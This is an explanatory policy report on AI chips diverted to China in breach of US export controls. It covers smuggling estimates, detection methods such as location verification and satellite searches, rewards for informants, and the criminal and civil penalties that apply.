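# Recovering diverted and illegally held AI chips: buybacks, criminal penalties and raids

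## What are diverted AI chips, and what does it mean to recover them?

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built to train and run artificial intelligence models. It performs a few kinds of arithmetic, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, and does many thousands of operations at once. The American company Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful ones, mainly to keep them from China, but many have still reached Chinese users.

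An export control is a rule that forbids sending listed goods to certain countries or users without a licence. Diversion means moving a chip from its declared buyer or destination to an unauthorised one. Recovery means removing the chip from an unauthorised user's possession through return, seizure or supervised destruction. Interdiction means that officials stop the chip before it reaches the unauthorised user.

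### The hardware and its price

Few buyers handle a bare chip. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, comes in two main forms: a card that slots into a standard server and fits easily into a suitcase, and a module that Nvidia mounts eight to a board. A server builder such as Dell or Supermicro adds ordinary processors, networking and power supplies to the board and sells the result as a single machine weighing about 130 kilograms. Newer systems are bigger. The Vera Rubin NVL72, which heads Nvidia's results for the quarter to October 2026, is a liquid-cooled rack that joins 72 chips. A smuggler can hide a card almost anywhere, but a rack of that kind runs only in a building with enough cooling and electricity to support it.

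Because models differ so much in power, analysts often count in H100-equivalents, units of computing capacity equal to one H100.

Nvidia publishes no list prices, and large customers negotiate their own. Press and analyst reports from 2023 and 2024 commonly put an H100 at $25,000 to $40,000 and a complete eight-chip server at around $300,000. Prices in late 2026 may be quite different, so these figures give only a sense of scale.

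AI chips lose value mainly because each new generation does the same work with less electricity and floor space. In 2025, the large cloud companies were depreciating their servers over roughly five to six years. If a $300,000 server loses value evenly over five years, it is worth $120,000 after three, so a slow recovery gets back much less value than the holder took. Rental prices fell faster than these depreciation schedules implied. Renting an H100 cost as much as $8 an hour in 2023 and often $2 to $3 by 2025.

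Export controls probably slow this decline in the countries they target, since the newer chips that would displace the old ones are the hardest to get. The H200, essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, is two generations behind Vera Rubin. Yet AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), relaying Reuters reporting, says several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the months before November 2026. A chip near the end of its useful life in Virginia may still be valuable in Shenzhen, and a government that wanted to buy it back would have to take its price there into account.

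### American export rules in late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. It measures chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The H200 has more memory but the same TPP, because TPP doesn't measure memory.

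Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Macau or any country in BIS Country Group D:5, which consists of the countries under an American arms embargo. The group has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Hong Kong counts as part of China for export control purposes. A firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of these places also needs a licence, wherever in the world it takes delivery. The law firm Hogan Lovells traces that provision to a rule of November 2023, and BIS confirmed in guidance that it was still in force.

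Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed it would refuse licences for China. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. The change took effect on 15 January 2026 through BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). For exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, BIS now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

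The conditions are detailed:

- The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from chips meant for American users.
- Shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test the chips in the United States before they leave, though it may test a sample from each batch.
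- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list any remote users from China and seven other places, among them Russia and Iran.

The relaxation covers only that one path. BIS still presumes it will refuse a licence to re-export an H200 to China from a third country, transfer it between holders inside China, or sell it to a Chinese company's data centre abroad. The same Chinese data centre can therefore hold both lawful and diverted H200s. Because the chips are otherwise identical, an investigator needs the serial numbers and paperwork to tell them apart.

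Under the January policy, Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, pressed his staff to speed up approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The Chinese government then restricted imports because it wants its companies to depend less on American technology. In November, around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne.

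Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2% of its data centre revenue. At an assumed $30,000 apiece, that is about 80,000 chips. If the estimate is right, the Hong Kong stock must have come largely from other sales. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the licensed chips to China, and its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not say why or for how long.

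The largest recent change came on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. It is an interim final rule, which means it is binding while the agency collects comments. Following an executive order on terminology, it uses the term "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence". Two of its provisions directly concern diversion.

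The first adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports.

The second deals with renting. A Chinese company can use a chip without possessing it by sending its work over the internet to a data centre in another country. Since 2009, BIS had held that providing computing power this way was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Now an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each, to companies based in the embargoed countries or Macau. Operators already providing this much have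 90 days to get a licence. The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, which pick products or posts to show to users.

The rental provision can also make a chip's use unlawful without anyone moving it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the provision applies when a data centre starts to serve such customers above the threshold after the original export, even if the present holder had no part in that sale. The law firm also calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements of this kind contestable. If BIS's reading prevails, some of the chips that American officials want shut down or returned will never have left their declared addresses, and so will not be diverted in the ordinary sense.

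More changes may follow within weeks. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Negotiators are also considering the Chip Security Act for the same package. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require that exported chips have a means of verifying whether they have been diverted. Software location checks or periodic on-site audits would qualify. Neither bill was law as of early December.

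### From the factory to an unauthorised user

In a typical hypothetical case of diversion, a server with eight AI chips ends up at a data centre in mainland China that has no licence for it.

Nvidia designs the chips, and the contract manufacturer TSMC fabricates them in Taiwan. A server builder buys a board of eight chips, assembles the server and records its serial numbers. The builder then sells the server to a reseller, a firm that supplies smaller customers the builder does not deal with directly.

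The reseller's customer is a front company, a business that exists to hide the real buyer. Suppose it has an office in Malaysia, a website and perhaps a small room of working computers to show visitors. It declares it will use the server itself, in Malaysia. This sale now needs a licence. Until November 2026 it needed none in practice, unless the company's ownership led back to China or another embargoed country.

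A freight forwarder, a company that arranges transport and customs papers for others, delivers the server to Malaysia. Soon afterwards, a second forwarder collects it under a new description and consignee and sends it through Hong Kong to the mainland. This second journey is the diversion, because it re-exports the server to China without a licence. The data centre that installs the server may have ordered it through the front company, or bought it from a broker and asked few questions.

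In some cases the reseller takes part in the scheme, and in others the goods leave directly from the United States under a false label. The builder may have been deceived, and a forwarder may have seen only sealed boxes and plausible documents, while the people behind the front company know everything. The front company is the easiest party to replace, because registering another costs very little compared with one server.

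The sums can be far larger than in this example. According to Johnson, US policymakers are scrutinising Megaspeed, which reportedly made deals worth $12 billion with Nvidia, and some of the chips involved may have gone to China.

### Three situations, three instruments

Where the server is when the authorities learn of it determines most of what they can do.

If the server is still in the United States, say in a forwarder's warehouse, American officers can detain it under ordinary customs and export law. This is called interdiction, and it is the easiest case because the server is in one place, the United States has jurisdiction, and the unauthorised user has not yet benefited from it. Officials in Malaysia or Singapore could also detain the server in transit, if their own law allowed it and they chose to act.

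Once the server is running in China, American officers cannot enter the building, and the Chinese government has no duty to enforce American export law. Recovery depends on the host government, the holder's decision to give the machine up, or outside pressure. The November rule relies on outside pressure. BIS says it will consider import restrictions, tighter licensing and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion. That threat matters more to Malaysia, which wants American chips for its own data centres, than to China, which is already under the controls and has been rejecting licensed chips.

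In the third situation, a government requires everyone who owns more than a certain number of AI chips to declare them, and anyone who doesn't is holding them illegally, even if the chips never crossed a border. At present this duty exists only in proposals, including draft treaties on advanced AI. An American company can buy H100s at home without getting a licence or registering them. The United States came closest to such a duty in October 2023, when President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect reports on very large computing clusters, on the order of 100,000 H100s. BIS proposed a reporting rule, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was finished. The Chip Security Act would not require domestic owners to declare their chips, since it covers only chips that go abroad. If a duty to declare were in force, a state could use its full police powers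 against undeclared holders, but it would first have to find out who they were.

Governments have three main ways to get chips back. In a buyback, the state pays holders to hand in their chips, often with an amnesty, which is a promise not to prosecute those who come forward by a set date. Criminal penalties, such as prison and fines, are meant to make people stop moving the chips or give them up. In raids and seizures, officers use legal authority to take the hardware, and the state can then become its owner through forfeiture, the legal procedure for taking ownership of property linked to a crime.

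Buybacks, criminal penalties and raids can be judged by their cost, their legitimacy and their effect on black markets. The money spent on payments to holders, investigations and court cases is weighed against the computing capacity removed. Buying back an old chip at a high price may be a poor bargain. Legitimacy depends on whether the state has legal authority over the holder, treats good-faith buyers fairly and, for chips abroad, has the other country's consent. The effect on black markets is the hardest to predict. A seizure removes chips, but it also makes the remaining ones scarcer and more profitable to smuggle. A buyback that paid more than the cost of smuggling a new chip would fund more smuggling.

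## How many diverted chips are there, and can they be found?

Smugglers hide their sales, so every total for diverted AI chips is extrapolated from the cases that reporters and prosecutors have uncovered. The main estimates suggest that several hundred thousand chips had reached China by the end of 2025. Those chips become much harder to find as the number in any one building falls.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

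Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, though they considered anything from 10,000 to several hundred thousand plausible. Most later work builds on this model from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

Grunewald and Fist used Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each unknown, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of totals. The most important unknowns are how many vendors sell controlled chips in China and how many chips each sells. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported about 70 such vendors and verified 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist let the number of vendors vary from 38 to 150, and average sales per vendor from 17 to 1,000 chips a month. Near the middle of those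 ranges, 75 vendors each selling 130 chips a month would sell 117,000 a year. The model also includes a one-in-five chance that smugglers were running front companies posing as cloud providers. Each front company would order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and pass on at least 40% of them.

The top of the range for sales per vendor is almost 60 times the bottom, which is the main reason the result is so uncertain. Reporters tend to hear about big deals, so the typical vendor may sell less than the press coverage implies, but the largest operations may never advertise. As a cross-check, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. If the sellers who stated their stock were typical, about 100,000 H100s were on offer in December 2024, though some of the listings were probably fake.

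The most detailed update is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's computing capacity. It estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's total AI computing capacity.

Epoch AI made its estimate in two ways. On the export side, it added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then assumed that investigators had detected between 10% and 80% of the trade, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. After discounting for false allegations and chips that never arrived, it got a median of 530,000. On the Chinese side, it adapted the CNAS vendor model and scaled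 that model up to account for buyers who import chips without a broker, which gave 700,000.

Two cases account for nine-tenths of the alleged diversions, and both are uncertain. In the larger one, American prosecutors accuse people at the server builder Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China, although other passages imply that at least half of the servers went there. The other case involves Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company under scrutiny in Washington, which had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 or so may be in China, in storage or at a site that Nvidia didn't visit.

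Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, also extended the CNAS figure into 2025. The table gives the medians from Epoch AI's comparison, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | to end of 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
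| Epoch AI | to end of 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The 140,000 and 660,000 figures differ mostly because CNAS counted chips in a single year, while Epoch AI counted computing capacity over two years. For 2024 alone, their chip counts are close. Epoch AI also assumed a more powerful mix of chips, including about as many Blackwells as older models in 2025, and a Blackwell has more than twice the computing capacity of an H100. It also had better evidence, including the Supermicro case, which prosecutors announced only in March 2026.

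The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has drafted a treaty to prevent the development of superintelligence, gives a rounder figure of 100,000 to 1 million H100s, which is consistent with all of these estimates. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS result and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model. If the sales per vendor are wrong, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

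The totals in the table exclude chips smuggled to Russia and chips rented to Chinese customers from data centres abroad, and none covers 2026. Smuggling may have slowed this year, since prosecutors disrupted several large operations, but Epoch AI doesn't offer a forecast.

### Why an untraced chip is not necessarily a smuggled one

Another way to look for hidden chips is to subtract the chips with a known owner from the number produced. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) do this in *How to Catch a GPU*, using Epoch AI's data on chip ownership. They work at the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory and want to know whether governments could enforce an international agreement on AI.

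Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It linked only 15% of the total, about 3 million chips, to identified facilities. Of the remaining 4.5 million chips, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

"Untraced" means only that public sources don't show which company owns the chip. A university with 64 H100s has no reason to announce them, and a private firm doesn't have to disclose which chips it owns. Chips attributed to China are often lawful too. Chinese companies legally imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s before the US government restricted that model, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the export rules. Treating all 4.5 million untraced chips as contraband would therefore exaggerate the problem many times over.

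A chip can be diverted even if its owner is known. A count based on sales could easily list Megaspeed's missing chips as traced, because they have a buyer on record.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could trace many of the 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. The limit holds only if known owners keep their chips where others expect them to be. Only 15% of chips have been traced to a specific facility, so a large company or a government could build a secret cluster from chips it is known to own. That share could rise, because Epoch AI was looking only for large data centres.

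### Records, inspections and trackers

Checking paper records is the cheapest way to start. An auditor can choose a random sample of exported chips and trace each one through contracts, shipping papers, customs filings and the receiving warehouse's log. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates this method's effectiveness as low, because smugglers can forge documents and the trail soon leads into a large network of small foreign resellers. American law gives exporters little reason to look further, since they commit a crime only if they break the rules wilfully. Grunewald and Fist propose that BIS require a report whenever an owner moves or sells more than 100 controlled chips in three months, if a foreign place or company is involved.

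C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched public records and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, or about 450 chips at $30,000 each. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. Such records give investigators names and routes, but these cases amount to well under 1% of the estimated trade, and C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

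An end-use check provides stronger evidence, but it is slow. An official visits the buyer to confirm that the goods are there and being used as declared. When Grunewald and Fist wrote, BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments also limit what BIS can investigate in China.

Smugglers have fooled inspectors as well. In a case that Grunewald and Fist take from press reports, a Chinese company ordered about 2,400 H100s through a broker in Malaysia. The broker kept the chips in rented space in a Malaysian data centre for some weeks in case Nvidia inspected them, then shipped them to China. The Supermicro defendants allegedly set up dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers in place of machines that were already gone. According to the indictment, one of them also posed as an assistant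 from a local law firm during the inspection.

Inspectors can detect a dummy by switching the machine on. Advanced AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key that a working chip can use to prove its identity, which a dummy can't do. But even a perfect inspection shows only where a chip was that day. Live video is cheaper than a visit and easier to repeat, though Avellar and Grunewald warn that a holder could replace the camera feed with AI-generated footage.

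They rate random return requests more highly. BIS would pick serial numbers from a register and give the holder perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. If a holder has diverted a share *f* of its chips and BIS requests *n* at random, the chance that it requests no missing chips is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With half the chips gone, five requests would expose the holder 97% of the time. With a tenth gone, BIS would need 29 requests to reach 95%. The requests would burden honest owners little, since data centres already replace faulty chips. But the method depends on a central register of serial numbers and owners, which BIS would have to create.

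Location trackers can follow chips in transit, when the chips are switched off and nobody can inspect them. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had secretly put trackers in some shipments of AI servers they considered likely to be diverted. A tracker can show the freight forwarder, the warehouse and sometimes the final address. But officials have to suspect a shipment before it leaves, and smugglers who know about the trackers can search the boxes for them.

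### Satellites and electricity

If nobody knows which building to inspect, a government can search satellite images for data centres. A data centre turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, and its cooling equipment makes it identifiable. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate how visible that equipment would be at different sizes.

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. It would fit into roughly 2,000 square metres but need large chillers or an array of cooling towers, which would look odd next to such a small building. A facility with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

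The 10-megawatt limit comes from a small test. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every one above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed the four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this shows detection is possible at 10 megawatts but doesn't show that it is impossible below that. Intelligence agencies may well do better.

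Electricity records are similarly limited because small clusters don't stand out in them. AI data centres often run day and night, so their power use stays unusually flat. A 2023 paper estimated that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and described this as probably too low. Investigators could check that many sites, though they would have to rule out cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills, which also use a lot of power around the clock. But a cluster of 100 H100s draws only about 100 kilowatts, and millions of ordinary commercial customers each draw about as much. Investigators also need the utility's cooperation, and its records won't show chips powered by the holder's own generator.

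A more basic weakness of satellite images is that they can show that a building is a data centre, but not whether the chips inside were exported with a licence. Chinese law doesn't prohibit the sale of chips that are under American export controls, so a Chinese buyer can install diverted chips in an openly run facility. The orders that reporters have documented are mostly between a few hundred and 5,000 chips, so a buyer who did want to hide them could do so in a facility well below the 10-megawatt limit.

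### Why finding hidden chips fails first

Satellites matter more under a treaty that requires all large clusters to be declared, because a hidden data centre would then itself be a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of such a treaty into three tasks: supervising chips governments know about, tracking newly made chips, and finding hidden ones. They ask which task would fail first if the treaty had to cover smaller and smaller clusters.

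Supervision would cost more as the number of sites grew, but it would still work, because inspectors know where the chips are, can monitor each one, and can cut the power if they have doubts. Inspectors could also still track new chips, because production is concentrated. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, only three companies make the memory they need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. An inspector at the factory can record a chip whether it is going into a cluster of 100,000 or of ten.

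How easily hidden chips can be found depends on the size of the cluster. As a facility shrinks, it needs less cooling, less power and fewer staff, and the number of ordinary buildings that resemble it rises from hundreds to millions. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could find most sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owners didn't try to hide them. If the owners did, even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 might escape notice. One draft treaty sets its threshold at 16 H100s, but the smallest cluster that satellites can reliably find is more than 600 times larger.

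The threshold would probably have to fall over time, because better algorithms let developers do the same work with less computing power. But if governments tracked all new production, they would need to find only the chips hidden before the treaty began. Those chips would wear out, and their owners couldn't replace them. Whether the search gets harder over time depends on whether algorithms improve faster than the hidden chips fail, which Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate.

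Their analysis also leaves out law, commercial secrecy and national sovereignty, which they accept may stop inspectors before any technical limit does. Such barriers already keep inspectors from checking chips in China.

### Location checks by the chip itself

Location verification gets around the problem of size because the chip itself helps to show where it is. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random message. The chip signs the message with its secret key and sends it back, and the landmark measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the reply must have come from within 1,000 kilometres of the landmark.

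A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply proves little because a congested or indirect route also adds delay. The owner would have to show that the chip is close to a landmark in a permitted country, and if the chip stopped replying, that would be a reason to investigate. Locations near borders require more precision. For example, Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a chip there would need a landmark close by and a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds.

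Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run, which is tiny compared with the chip industry's profits. Developers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is working on its own, reportedly starting with Blackwell chips. An attacker could still cheat by taking over a landmark and falsifying its measurements, or by using unusually fast private connections to make a chip seem closer than it is.

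The method doesn't work until someone installs the chip and connects it to a network, so it can't detect a diversion in transit. It is also better at showing that a chip has gone missing than at finding it. If a server in Malaysia stops responding, BIS learns its serial number and who bought it, but not which building in China it is in. That information may be enough to prosecute the buyer or stop the next sale. Chips that reached China before such checks existed are even harder to find, because their holders have no reason to install the software.

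Congress may soon require some kind of check. The original Chip Security Act of May 2025 would have required location verification within six months, while the March 2026 version allows a year. The bill would now accept companies' own statements as well as location signals and inspections, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). These statements would add very little, since front companies already make false declarations. Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, so a holder could prepare for them.

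The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called its requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia staff told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could meet them. Nvidia's work on location checks makes his account easier to believe.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. The text includes the Chip Security Act, according to a Bloomberg report cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Bloomberg expected both chambers to hold their final votes within days.

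### Rewards for informants

A large diversion scheme needs brokers, sales staff, forwarders, accountants and technicians, and any of them may know where the chips went. A technician can also tell investigators things that satellite images can't show, such as which servers in an ordinary data centre came through a front company. Smaller sites employ fewer people, so this source is also weaker for them, but even a cluster of a few hundred chips has a seller and someone to maintain it.

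BIS already pays for some tips, but Grunewald and Fist consider the rewards too weak to have much effect on smuggling. They recommend copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties their information leads to. The SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people since 2011, which implies that their tips led to between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties. Grunewald and Fist say that several smuggling cases from 2024 could each have led to a penalty of over $200 million. At the SEC's rates, an informant in such a case would receive at least $20 million.

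The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would set up a programme on this model at BIS. Penalties for export violations would go into an Export Compliance Accountability Fund, which would pay for the awards and for investigating tips. BIS would have 120 days after the bill became law to open a secure website for reports, according to New Kerala (2026). The bill would also keep informants' identities confidential and protect them from retaliation, according to Rocco's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports the bill.

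Grunewald and Fist want foreigners to qualify for awards, since most violations probably happen outside the United States. The SEC has received tips from at least 130 countries. They would also let private individuals sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty. Such lawsuits brought in about 90% of the $2.2 billion the government recovered under its main anti-fraud law in the 2022 financial year.

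A reward drawn from penalties pays the informant only if BIS collects a fine, whether or not anyone recovers the chips. If the violator is a shell company in Malaysia with no money, there may be no fine to share, even if the informant knows exactly where the servers are. A fixed payment for each recovered chip would better encourage recovery. Within China, money may not be enough, because people who help American investigators risk punishment by the security services.

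The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 20 May 2026, after the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a matching bill on 22 April, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The Senate's bill appears to be still waiting for a vote of the full House, and it isn't one of the three chip bills that AIAIAI.FYI lists in the defence package. It will lapse if the House doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

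## Which crimes cover moving or holding a diverted chip?

Owning an AI chip is not in itself a crime under American law. Prosecutors instead charge people involved with a diverted server under export, smuggling and fraud laws that apply to all kinds of goods. Those laws cover almost everyone who knowingly helps a chip leave the country illegally. Whether they also cover someone who keeps, repairs or houses the chip depends mainly on what that person knew.

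### Offences and maximum penalties

The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which makes it a crime to wilfully break an export rule, or to attempt, conspire or help to do so. The U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties* sets maximum penalties of 20 years in prison for an individual and a $1 million fine. Prosecutors often add or substitute other charges.

| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | Longest prison term |
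|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | The defendant wilfully broke an export rule, or tried, conspired or helped to do so | 20 years |
| Smuggling goods out of the country | The defendant knowingly sent goods abroad illegally, or handled them beforehand knowing that someone would | 10 years |
| General conspiracy | The defendant agreed with someone else to commit a federal crime or defraud the government, and one of them took a step towards it | 5 years |
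| False statements | The defendant knowingly lied to the federal government about something that mattered | 5 years |
| Money laundering | The defendant disguised the proceeds of certain crimes, or moved money across the US border to promote one | 20 years |

The smuggling offence covers people who buy, hide or sell goods before export, such as a warehouse owner in Texas who hides a server. It doesn't cover people who receive the goods afterwards, such as a technician who repairs that server in Shenzhen, unless they also helped to get it there.

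Conspiracy charges are useful when officers stop a shipment, because the agreement is itself a crime. The choice of charge affects the maximum sentence, since conspiracy under the Export Control Reform Act carries the Act's full 20-year maximum. Operation Gatekeeper was an investigation into a network accused of smuggling H100s and H200s to China. One defendant faced up to 20 years for conspiring to violate the Act and another faced up to 10 for conspiring to smuggle, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

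Prosecutors can also combine charges. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor in the Supermicro case, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The last two charges concern deceiving the government, so prosecutors can use them against people who mislead inspectors.

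Money laundering law can cover the buyer's payment. A company in the Gatekeeper case received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China. Sending money into the United States with the intent to promote smuggling is a crime even if the sender earned the money lawfully, but prosecutors must prove that intent.

### Civil penalties

BIS can also punish violations itself, without a criminal trial. For each violation, it can impose a fine of up to about $374,000 (the 2025 figure, adjusted for inflation from $300,000) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The maximum for selling a $300,000 server would therefore be $600,000, and one shipment can involve several violations.

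BIS's penalty guidelines, which CustomsMobile reproduces, generally value a leased item at the price of the lease. Double a $50,000 rental is $100,000, which is less than the fixed amount, so the fixed amount would set the limit instead.

For a large company, losing the right to trade may be worse than a fine. BIS can revoke a violator's licences or issue a denial order, which bars it from exporting controlled American goods and bars others from supplying it with them. A server builder could hardly operate under such an order, but a front company with no other business would lose very little.

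In civil cases, BIS doesn't have to prove fault for a basic violation such as exporting without a licence. A company deceived by a customer can still be liable, although BIS considers the company's conduct when setting the penalty.

### What the defendant has to know

In criminal export cases, the Justice Department (2024) defines a wilful act as one that the person knows is illegal. The person doesn't have to know which rule it breaks. A broker who sends a server to China knowing that this is illegal therefore acts wilfully, even if he has never read the licensing rules.

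Appeal courts have mostly taken a similar view of arms-export and sanctions laws, which also require wilfulness. The D.C. Circuit (2019) held that prosecutors need not show that a defendant had read or known about the licensing provisions themselves. The Seventh Circuit was stricter in a case about military aircraft parts. ISBA's *U.S. v. Dobek* (2015) summarises its holding that the jury must find that the defendant knew the parts were on the list of prohibited exports. If courts applied that test to chips, prosecutors could probably meet it against an H100 dealer, but would find it harder against a freight forwarder whose paperwork lists "computer parts".

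Long chains of resellers make it hard to prove that a seller knew the chips were being diverted, because each firm sees only the next sale. The people behind a front company may be the only ones who know the real destination, and they may be abroad. Prosecutors need evidence of what each defendant knew, usually from messages, payments or a cooperating witness.

Attempts to hide a sale can supply that evidence. In an ammunition case, the Fourth Circuit treated the defendant's cover-up as a clear sign that he knew he was doing wrong, according to McGuireWoods' *Violations of the ITAR, EAR or OFAC Regulations* (2014). The false labels in the Gatekeeper case and the dummy servers in the Supermicro case could have the same effect, though they prove much less about people who saw only the original order.

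BIS can rely on a broader definition of knowledge, which includes awareness of a "high probability" that something is true. Officials can infer this awareness if a person ignores known facts or avoids learning more. In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard, which would have made it easier to penalise careless sellers, but the definition still uses the "high probability" test.

BIS applied this test to Cadence Design Systems, which makes tools for designing chips, by combining what employees in different departments knew. *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (Carlson, 2025) explains how the company came to pay $140 million over sales to a front for China's National University of Defense Technology, which BIS had placed on its list of restricted parties in 2015. The front's address closely matched one on the campus, Cadence technicians had installed hardware at the university,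 and finance staff had noticed that the customer had no internet presence or credit history. BIS didn't allege that the company's only export compliance officer had known these facts.

Written assurances from the customer didn't reduce Cadence's penalty. The case gives chip sellers a reason to investigate suspicious buyers, even if prosecutors couldn't prove a crime. Carlson notes, however, that combining employees' knowledge can establish what a company knew but not what it intended. That makes this method less useful in criminal cases.

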